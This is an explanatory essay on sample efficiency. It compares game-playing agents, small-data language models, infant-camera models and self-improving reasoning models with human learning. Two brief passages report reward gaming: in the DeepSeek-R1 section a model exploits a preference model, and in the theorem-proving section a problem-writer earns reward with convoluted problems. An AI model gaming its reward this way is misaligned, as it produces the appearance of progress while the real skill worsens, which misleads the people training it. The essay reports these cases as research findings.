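OpenAI Five needed surprisingly little computation for its 45,000 years of play. Berner and his colleagues' figure converts to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifteenth of the central estimate for a human upbringing. That is roughly 5 × 10^10 FLOP per second of play, about 1/20,000 of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

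The team spent much of the ten months working out how to train the system. About every two weeks, they changed the network, the rewards or the game version, carrying the trained network over each time. They then trained a new network from scratch with the final settings. This training took two months and a fifth of the computation, and the new network won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. The shorter run was only possible because of what the team had learned in the previous ten months.

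More hardware shortened training, but not in proportion. Early in training, processing eight times as much experience at once made learning only about 2.5 times faster. Berner and colleagues suspect that the benefit grows later in training, when the problem gets harder.

OpenAI Five also played a restricted game, with 17 of the 117 characters and hand-written rules for buying items. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams found ways to beat it.

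### StarCraft II and human data

DeepMind's AlphaStar had more human help. It plays StarCraft II, in which players build an economy and an army in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate players in 971,000 recorded human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players.

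Twelve agents then practised against each other and against saved earlier versions for 44 days. Some were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, because ordinary self-play can get stuck in a cycle where A learns to beat B, B beats C, and C beats A. The final agents reached Grandmaster level, ranking above 99.8% of players, but this doesn't show that they could beat the best professionals.

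The human games made a large difference. In a shorter, simplified experiment, an agent that used human data throughout training reached a rating of 1,540. One trained without any human data reached only 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent. A beginner who tries flying units at random will lose, because using them well takes thousands of correct steps in a row. An agent learning by trial and error therefore rarely discovers that they are worth building. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but Vinyals and colleagues consider finding new strategies by naive self-play intractable.

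The widely quoted figure of up to 200 years of play per agent, which HEXUS reports, comes from an earlier version's 14-day run. In the 44-day run, each agent played 16,000 matches at once, which would amount to about 1,900 years of play at normal game speed. The rate at which the system processed the data suggests about 1,100 years. The run used 384 TPUs, which The Register (2019) calculated would cost an outside customer $3.2 million to rent.

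The table converts board games to years of continuous play at one hour per game. For human professionals, it uses Brockman's estimate for Dota 2, which assumes eight hours a day, and the ten-year rule of thumb for the other games.

| System | Human games used | Training time | Experience | Training hardware | Level reached | Human professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | None | 3 days | 4.9 million games (560 years) | GPUs | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee | About 10 years |
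| AlphaGo Zero, second run | None | 40 days | 29 million games (3,300 years) | GPUs | 89–11 against a version that beat top professionals 60–0 | About 10 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | None | 9 hours | 44 million games (5,000 years) | 5,016 TPUs | Far above Stockfish | About 10 years |
| AlphaZero, shogi | None | 12 hours | 24 million games (2,700 years) | 5,016 TPUs | Won 91% against Elmo | About 10 years |
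| AlphaZero, Go | None | 13 days | – | 5,016 TPUs | Won 61% against AlphaGo Zero | About 10 years |
| OpenAI Five | None | 180 days over 10 months | 45,000 years | Up to 1,536 GPUs for updates, plus machines running the games | Beat the world champions | 4 to 7 years |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 | 44 days after imitation | Roughly 1,000 to 2,000 years per agent | 384 TPUs | Above 99.8% of ranked players | About 10 years |

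### Atari and learning from two hours of play

The programs may have needed much less experience than these totals. Simulated games were easy to generate, so the engineers had little reason to limit them. Atari video games are a better test of sample efficiency, because researchers eventually gave programs the same amount of practice as people.

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a deep reinforcement learning program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, while the professional tester it was compared with had practised each game for about two hours. The program reached at least three quarters of the tester's score on 29 of the games.

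A later benchmark limited programs to roughly two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, about 500 times less than the 2015 program had. EfficientZero (2021) was the first agent to reach human scores under this limit, with an average nearly twice the human score and a median slightly above it. It learns a model of how the game responds to its actions and uses that model to plan ahead, so it can practise partly on predicted play, which doesn't count towards the two hours.

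"Bigger, Better, Faster" (2023) described an agent that reached about the same level without planning. It used a larger network, learned from each stored moment many times, and periodically reset part of the network so that it didn't overfit to its earliest experience. OpenAI Five's method couldn't reuse data this way. In Berner and colleagues' experiments, using each piece of data two or three times could halve the learning speed, and using it eight times could prevent competent play.

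Better methods can reduce the amount of experience a machine needs for a given skill, and on these games they reduced it several hundredfold within eight years. They also required more computation per hour of play. The comparison with people is limited, because the average includes games on which the agents still did much worse than the tester, and two hours of practice isn't enough to make a person an expert at Atari games. The tester also already knew what a ladder or a ball was, while the agents began with random networks.

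### A learning rule that people didn't design

In all of these systems, people designed the rule by which the program learns from experience. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a way to automate this step. Many agents played many games while a second network received their actions, predictions and rewards as input. This network acted as the learning rule by setting the targets towards which each agent changed its outputs. The researchers then adjusted the network so that agents trained with it earned more reward.

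The rule they obtained from 57 Atari games did better on those games than existing hand-designed rules, including the one used by MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. It also worked well on games not used in the search.

This could shorten the time spent finding a working method more than the training time, since finding one took decades in chess and most of the ten months in Dota 2. But the search for a learning rule also takes trial and error on a large scale, and it depends on having many simulated games with scores. People still chose the games and designed the agents' networks. The result shows that a machine can improve on human-designed learning rules where experiments are easy to run, but it isn't yet evidence that a machine could find a rule for general intelligence.

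### Why games were fast, and what general intelligence lacks

AlphaZero could practise entirely in simulation, using the rules of chess during its search to calculate exactly which position each move would lead to. Dota 2 was slower to simulate. OpenAI ran the games at about half normal speed, because this let slightly more than twice as many run in parallel. To collect 250 years of play per day at that speed, it needed about 180,000 games at once. If a skill required physical robots, a laboratory with 1,000 of them would take 45 years to match the Dota 2 system's total of 45,000 years of experience.

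OpenAI acknowledges that so much experience can be impractical outside games and simulations. It also reports that it trained a robotic hand to turn a block entirely in simulation, and the skill carried over to a real hand. This is encouraging for narrow physical skills, but general intelligence also involves other people, institutions and scientific experiments, and nobody has a simulator of these that is both accurate and fast.

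Games also have a clear score. A chess program can work out from the rules alone whether it has won. In Dota 2, the win-or-loss result was not quite enough for training, so the OpenAI team used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for things such as collecting resources. General intelligence has no agreed score that anyone can calculate, although self-learning should be easier in areas where answers can be reliably checked, such as mathematics and programming.

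Finally, a game's rules define everything that can happen in it, and AlphaZero had the full rules of chess from the start. Dota 2 changed during training, and the network that OpenAI kept adapting ended up weaker than the one it trained from scratch. Learning to play more characters was also slow. After several weeks of training with up to 25 characters, the system played the new ones at about the 95th percentile of human players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match against OG. A general system would constantly face new tasks and changing conditions, with no final version of its environment on which to retrain from scratch.

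Self-play also keeps practice at the right difficulty, but only because the opponent improves too. A disease is no easier to cure when the researcher is a beginner, so proposals to extend self-play to all knowledge need another source of suitable tasks. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work for any two-team zero-sum game, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies can run in parallel, but most of what people learn in twenty years meets neither condition.

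## Experiments on how much experience children and machines need

Language is one of the many things people learn without a simulator or a score, and it is the subject of the most widely quoted comparison between a child and a machine. A person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, according to *Brains over Bots* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' announcement of a paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In the paper, the psychologist Caroline Rowland and her colleagues explain how children learn language in a few years.

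### Where the 92,000 years come from

The announcement gives no calculation, but simple arithmetic gets close to the figure. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts the training text of GPT-3, the forerunner of the first ChatGPT, at 5 × 10^11 tokens (words or pieces of words). Spread over 92,000 years, that is 5.4 million tokens a year, or about 15,000 a day. Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or 1.2 to 12 million a year, so 5.4 million would be fairly ordinary for a child. Across his range, a child would need between about 42,000 and 420,000 years to hear as much text as GPT-3 was trained on.

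The 92,000 years are therefore an experience time. They count only words and depend on how fast the words arrive. Cotra's figure for reading the same text, 100 lifetimes, is less than a tenth as long, because someone who reads all day gets through far more words than a child hears. The training itself took weeks, because thousands of chips processed the text in parallel.

"At the same rate" is also a little misleading, because the calculation counts all the text the developers used, not just the text the model needed to reach a four-year-old's level of language. They kept training it past that point, and by the end ChatGPT could also write computer code and summarise contracts.

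Frank compares GPT-3 with people of different ages. A five-year-old has heard between 6 million and 60 million words. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million. GPT-3 was trained on over a thousand times as much text as that 20-year-old has taken in, and about 80,000 times as much as a five-year-old who has heard 6 million words. Yet even that five-year-old can reason about unfamiliar tasks, such as the rules of a new board game.

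Training sets have since grown a lot. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. At 5.4 million a year, a person would need more than six million years to take in as much text as Qwen3. Developers kept adding text because it made the models better at a wide range of things, and they had little reason to find out how much was necessary, so the larger training set doesn't mean that Qwen3 learns more slowly than GPT-3. As Frank says, sample efficiency hasn't been a priority in a field that relies on scale.

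### Language models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, prioritises sample efficiency. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers give all the models the same tests. A child who hears 5.4 million words a year would take about 18 years to hear 100 million words and just under two years to hear 10 million.

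Teams may choose their own text, but the organisers supply a collection. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists about 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from the Simple English Wikipedia and the rest from adult conversation, so less than a third of the collection resembles what a toddler hears.

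According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the winners of the first round did better on the competition's tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on about 20,000 times as much text. One successful team in 2023 remixed its sentences to create more training examples, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes as feeling a bit like cheating, though the rules allowed it. The best model of 2024, GPT-BERT, practiced both predicting the next word and filling in hidden words, so it got more practice out of each sentence.

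The 2024 round also showed that models improved when they were trained on the same text more times. Children don't hear every sentence of their childhood hundreds of times, so from 2025 the organisers capped training at a billion words in total, or ten passes through the 100-million-word collection. The best version of GPT-BERT, retrained under the new limit as a baseline, still won, scoring 63.0 on the language tasks against 58.4 for the best new entry in the 100-million-word track. With only 10 million words, the best new entry scored 58.3, a point above the baseline in that track and about five points below the best score with 100 million words.

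The models learned grammar best. One test uses pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives that one a higher probability. Some entries scored close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on this test. In another test, models have to form the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed". Their scores stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise, which Charpentier and colleagues think may mark a change from memorising forms to learning a rule.

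Models lagged in other abilities. They remained below people at language comprehension, and on a test of everyday knowledge they scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Another group tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant, and found that models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

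The most serious failure concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples. The organisers had hoped to test the models this way, but gave up because the ability doesn't develop reliably from so little text. They cite earlier research which found that the internal circuits it requires form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At a child's rate of listening, that would take between 460 and 920 years, around a hundred times longer than a child takes. This is much less than 92,000, but arguably a better measure of the gap because it refers to the amount needed for a particular ability.

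In a paper on the first round, Wilcox and other organisers (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from roughly as many words as a human encounters, though not yet through mechanisms plausible for a human mind. This weakens the claim that grammar cannot be learned without either innate rules or an enormous amount of text.

The competition puts the machines at a disadvantage in computation. The larger GPT-BERT model has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the central estimate for a human upbringing. The organisers didn't limit computation directly, and they doubt that any entry exceeds what a child has available. A much larger network might learn more from the same 100 million words, but it would also tend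 to memorise them, and nobody has shown how to prevent this at the scale of a brain.

Rowland and her colleagues think that children learn quickly because they take part in conversations. BabyLM tested a crude version of this in 2025 by letting models learn from a larger "teacher" model. In the winning system, the student completed a story, the teacher graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning made well-graded completions more likely. The system scored 54.4 on the language tasks, below GPT-BERT, which had no teacher. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that no model with a teacher beat the best of those without, and that no entry trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. Having a story graded is a poor substitute for talking with a parent, so I wouldn't put much weight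 on the teacher results as evidence against Rowland's explanation.

The fourth round, in 2026, no longer has separate tracks for teachers and pictures, but teams may still use both. It adds a track in which models train on 100 million words split among English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers planned to present the results at a workshop in Budapest in late October.

### Learning from an infant's camera

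Text leaves out what a child sees while people are talking, so researchers have tried to capture it by strapping cameras to infants' heads. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published a model trained on 61 hours of video from one child, about 1% of the time the child was awake between the ages of six months and two years. The model received single frames paired with whatever people were saying at that moment, and learned to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. Vong says in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* that the model had no built-in clues about how language works.

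When the researchers named an object and showed the model four pictures from the child's world, it chose the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a general-purpose learner can learn to connect some words with objects from a very small part of one child's experience. The model learned names for common things like balls and cribs, but it couldn't speak.

Later work used more video. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trained on 478 hours from three infants, recorded for about two hours a week from roughly 6 to 32 months of age. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used BabyView, a collection of 863 hours from 31 children, which is 14 times as much footage as Vong's team had. On a new test of words and simple grammar where guessing gives 50%, its two models scored only 53.6% and 50.5%, while models trained on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web scored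 between 78.8% and 93.4%.

This difference is partly due to the tests. Vong's main test used common objects and scenes from the same child's recordings, while Lin and colleagues also tested rarer words, grammatical constructions and cartoon images. Their finding suggests that the earlier model's learning was narrow, but doesn't show that it learned nothing.

Lin and colleagues blame the weak match between what infants hear and what they see in ordinary life. A caption describes its picture, but a parent holding a spoon may be talking about grandmother's visit. They measured how much better real pairs of image and speech match than random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned photographs scored 0.916 and the infant recordings 0.012, so the infants' pairs matched hardly better than random ones. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), an analysis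 of 325 hours of speech around 19 children, had also found few close matches.

To check that this was the cause, they trained the same kinds of model on a similar number of captioned photographs, then mixed up some or all of the captions. The better model scored 66.5% with correct captions, 64.6% with half of them wrong, 61.2% with three quarters wrong and 48.8% with all of them wrong. Even the score with three quarters wrong was far above its result on the infant recordings. A model can evidently tolerate many misleading pairs if the rest are clear. Home video has few clear pairs, and its images are also blurry and repetitive.

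Adding video didn't help with language itself either. A model trained only on the transcripts of the infant recordings scored 72.4% on tests of grammar and word meaning, and 71.4% after the researchers also trained it to connect the words with the video. As in BabyLM, the model learned a fair amount of grammar from words alone.

Children somehow learn from this same material. They follow a parent's gaze, notice pointing and remember what someone mentioned a minute ago. Lin and colleagues suggest building these abilities into future models, and have turned their test into an open competition in which models may train only on BabyView. If an entry comes close to the web-trained models, the obstacle was the learning method rather than the amount of data.

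### Robots with a childhood

A learner also can't interact with anything in a recording. A child who wonders what a word means can point at something or put it in their mouth. Developmental robotics tries to give machines this kind of experience too, by building a robot with a few simple abilities and letting it acquire others in roughly the order infants do. This is close to the child machine Turing proposed.

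In one of the better-known experiments, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or hit (*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, 2007). The robot predicted the result of each action and chose the activities in which its predictions were improving fastest, so it moved on from what it had mastered and from what it couldn't learn. It began with aimless movements and later concentrated on the toys that responded, though nobody had set that order. Other groups have used the iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a three-and-a-half-year-old, to work on skills such as reaching, crawling and learning the names of objects.

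None of these robots developed adult abilities. Mark Stefik and Robert Price observe in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) that such projects have typically stopped short of the abilities of a two-year-old, before speech becomes fluent. They call this the "Toddler Barrier". A robot that could talk would then face a second barrier, because it would still have to learn to read, and to read sceptically, before it could use what other people have written.

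It's hard to tell whether the barrier reflects a flaw in the approach or just a lack of effort. A robot that learns in real time needs two years to gain a two-year-old's experience, it breaks down, and developmental projects have never had budgets like those for language models. Still, after about 25 years of such work, no machine has gone from infancy to school age by living through it. Estimates of a twenty-year robot childhood therefore assume a method that hasn't yet worked for the first two years.

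### What evolution and the senses contribute

All these comparisons count a child's experience from birth. A common objection is that this leaves out the head start from evolution, which Frank lists first among his explanations for the data gap. On this view, 92,000 years is not particularly long, because pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together.

His second explanation is that children receive much more than words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put numbers on this in 2024. A large language model trained on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have about two million fibres. If each fibre carries ten bytes per second, then

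16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10^15 bytes.

The child has therefore seen about 50 times as much data as the model has read. In later talks, LeCun assumed one byte per second for each fibre and a larger model trained on about 10^14 bytes of text, which makes the two amounts of data roughly equal.

Counting bytes reverses the original comparison. At two bytes per token, GPT-3's whole training text is about 10^12 bytes. Even by LeCun's lower estimate, a child's eyes deliver that much in 140 waking hours, or less than two weeks, whereas the child would need 92,000 years to hear that much language.

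Neither unit measures how much there is to learn. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what it saw a moment before, and looking at a wall produces as many bytes as looking at a page of text. Children born blind receive none of LeCun's visual bytes, yet they learn to speak and reason much as others do. This is a strong objection to the idea that sight explains the gap in language. It doesn't refute LeCun's broader claim that machines will need something like sight to understand the physical world. The poor results with BabyView don't settle that claim either, because 863 hours is only about 5% of what a four-year-old has seen.

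Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, responded to the evolution objection in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He granted that evolution may well have prepared people for seeing, hearing and moving about, which our ancestors needed to do for a very long time. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and neither existed for nearly all of human evolution. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, which a machine might share if someone discovered it.

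I find this persuasive against the idea that evolution supplied the content of what people know, since genes can't encode knowledge of Python. It is weaker against the idea that evolution supplied the learning method, because a large enough search might find a good general learner, and Sutskever doesn't say how long engineers would need to find theirs. Teachers have also spent centuries simplifying the mathematics that students learn. But language models read the same textbooks, and far more of them, so teaching can't be the whole explanation.

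### Unfamiliar games

Sutskever's argument is a reason to compare people and machines on tasks that neither evolution nor written text has prepared them for. The closest current test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) gives the total as 135 games: 25 public ones with 183 levels, and 110 that the organisers keep private for testing.

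The score depends on how much experience the player uses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions the system takes on a level, a, with a human baseline, h, from people who were playing for the first time:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If people need 10 actions and the system needs 100, it scores 1%. If it needs twice as many actions as people, it scores 25%. A level the system never finishes scores zero, and later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures sample efficiency, not speed or computation.

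People can solve all of the games. The best score by a leading model at the March release was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the foundation's April revision of its paper. On 24 July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model each screen and passes on its moves. The model scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to the provider, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input as a game gets longer.

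The 0.50%, 30.16% and 62.7% scores are comparable, but the 99.9% comes from a different set-up. If a system finished every level and was equally inefficient on each, a score of 0.50% would mean it took 14 times as many actions as people, 30.16% would mean 1.8 times and 62.7% about 1.3 times. But unfinished levels also lower the scores. The gap between the scores with the two harnesses suggests that much of what Astra still lacked was a good way to keep track of what it had already seen. People do that without extra software, but the problem seems easier to solve than being unable to work out the rules.

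This result does not show that machines now learn like children, and the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Astra came to the games after a vast amount of pretraining, and developers could practise on the public games and others like them, so the games were unfamiliar only to a degree. The human players also had decades of experience before they saw their first grid. For short, self-contained tasks like these, the large difference between models and people is now in the experience that comes before the task. A model that has this experience can learn a new game in about as many moves as a person.

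## Experiments in which language models teach themselves

Pretrained language models can improve through practice in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results. Eight days of practice raised one model's score on a high-school mathematics competition from 16% to 78%. But the model had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, so eight days is a poor estimate of how long it took to learn mathematics.

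### Sixteen attempts at one problem

One training problem might be to add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The training data contain the answer, 2,418, but no worked solution. The model writes, say, 16 solutions, choosing each piece of text partly at random so that the solutions differ. Four might end in 2,418 and the other twelve in 2,733, because those twelve count the multiples of 15 twice. A program ignores the reasoning and compares each final number with the stored answer, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

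Training then compares each reward r with those of the whole group:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation.

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one A = −0.58. The next step adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the correct solutions more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to A. The model becomes slightly more likely to subtract whatever it has counted twice, which may also help with other counting problems. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code on test cases instead of comparing numbers.

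The method is crude. If two mistakes cancel out and give the correct answer, 2,418, training reinforces both. If all 16 solutions are right, or all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Useful practice problems are therefore ones the model solves in some attempts but not all.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual step of first training the model on worked solutions. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

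Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model went through roughly 208,000 different questions 1.6 times and wrote 5.3 million solutions. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's score. When it answered each question many times and only its most common answer was graded, it scored 86.7%.

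Some AIME solutions may have been in the pretraining text, which runs to July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that overlapped with test questions, but acknowledges that this doesn't catch paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics competition held after the cutoff, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of the result.

The solutions grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had rewarded the model only for getting the right answer, not for checking its work. Scores also jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution, so part of the improvement came from spending more computation on each answer.

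The run took 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or about 101,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $202,000, not counting earlier experiments with a smaller model. The experience time was much longer. A person working without a break would need about 120 years to produce the 5.3 million solutions at 12 minutes each, the average time the AIME allows per problem.

Pretraining took 26 times as many chip-hours as the reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took 3.7 days on 2,048 of the same chips. This comes to 55 days, or 2.66 million chip-hours. At the listening rate used for the Max Planck Institute's figure of 92,000 years, a person would need 2.7 million years to hear all the training text.

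Reinforcement learning couldn't have replaced this stage. When AlphaZero played random moves against itself, games still ended in wins and losses, so it could start learning immediately. A language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces would produce a given two-piece answer about once in ten billion attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward.

R1-Zero's abilities were also narrow. It mixed English and Chinese within one solution and scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following. The final R1 model scored 87.6 after further training that included human-reviewed examples and rewards from a model of human preferences. Such preference models are easier to exploit than a check against a stored answer. When DeepSeek rewarded a model for answers that a preference model rated as helpful, the ratings kept rising while the model got worse at programming.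 Training without human examples or preferences is therefore limited to subjects where a program can recognise a right answer.

### Models that write their own problems

R1-Zero learned from questions that people had collected. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, that writes its own. Acting as the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program and records the output. Acting as the solver, the same model then has to work out whichever part is missing: the output, an input that would produce the output, or the program itself from examples of what it does. Python checks the answer.

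The proposer receives a reward of 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver solves only rarely. It serves the same purpose as an equally strong opponent in self-play.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which Alibaba had pretrained with a focus on code. Its average score in mathematics and programming rose from 40.2 to 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, a larger gain than in programming, although all the practice tasks were about code.

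Gains depended heavily on the starting model. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion one 13.2, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2. On tests similar to the practice tasks, the smallest version seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones were still improving. "Absolute zero" refers only to the data the researchers added, since all of these models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code.

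Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dropped the external checker as well. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the question-writer's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The *R-Zero* abstract reports gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. But the majority can be wrong, in which case training reinforces a mistake.

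In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero with the same 4-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4, stayed roughly level and began to decline in round 9. To see why, they trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. By round 3 the difference had fallen to zero, which suggests that the questions and answers no longer contained much that was new. Their remedy gives unfamiliar material more weight and stops training when too little of it is left. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent the process from running out of new material.

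The loss of variety can happen even faster. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), nearly all of it happened between the first and second rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that the loss is hard to notice partly because questions can look different and still require the same reasoning. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) steered the question-writer towards neglected areas of mathematics and beat R-Zero by about four points on two tests. This is useful, but far from the open-ended improvement that self-play produced in Go.

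### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) kept such a system improving for much longer. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The problem-writer takes a theorem that the solver hasn't managed to prove and writes a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, gives lower scores to irrelevant or convoluted problems. Without the Guide, the writer learned to earn rewards with needlessly complicated problems, more than 80% of which had conclusions of the form "A or B".

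After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover. However, the small model had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, eight per round, while the large model had four. The small model was credited with a theorem if any of its attempts succeeded.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer comparison. Bailey and his colleagues fitted curves to the number of theorems proved and estimated where each method would level off. Self-play passed the estimated limit of the best ordinary method in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated limit was 7% higher. So self-made problems helped the model prove more theorems, though on this estimate it would still level off.

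Although the method is called "self-play", the system also had help from people and from earlier training. People had written most of the original problems on which the target theorems were based. The researchers read the generated problems during a long test run and revised the Guide's instructions whenever they found a flaw. The starting model had already been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning in Lean.

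### Whether practice adds abilities

When practice raises a score, the model may have learned something new, or it may do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by allowing many attempts. A measure called pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

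A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt from 1% to 80%, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts rises only from 92% to almost 100%.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare pretrained models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that they found this training often improved results on the first attempt but didn't increase the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. Yue and colleagues also found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend its range. These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable,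 while learning from a stronger model adds new ones.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model has produced, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves. Training can also make the model rely so heavily on its most common approach that it stops trying unusual ones that occasionally worked. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek drew a compatible conclusion from R1-Zero. They write in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock.

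Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that the earlier runs were too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed however many attempts it was given. The improvement was largest where the starting model was weak, and much smaller in areas where it was already strong, such as mathematics. Yue's comparison mainly covered mathematics and programming, which helps explain why his results differed.

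*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice could teach a model something new even though it only rewards what the model already does. A model can practise small steps that it sometimes gets right, and then combine them into solutions it never produced before. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time.

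A test with 256 attempts would almost certainly not detect this ability in the original model, even though the model could already do every step. So whether the trained model has gained an ability or become more reliable is partly a matter of definition. Allowing many attempts can also overstate a model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Because a high score with many attempts isn't enough to show understanding, Yue and his colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems, and they found valid reasoning.

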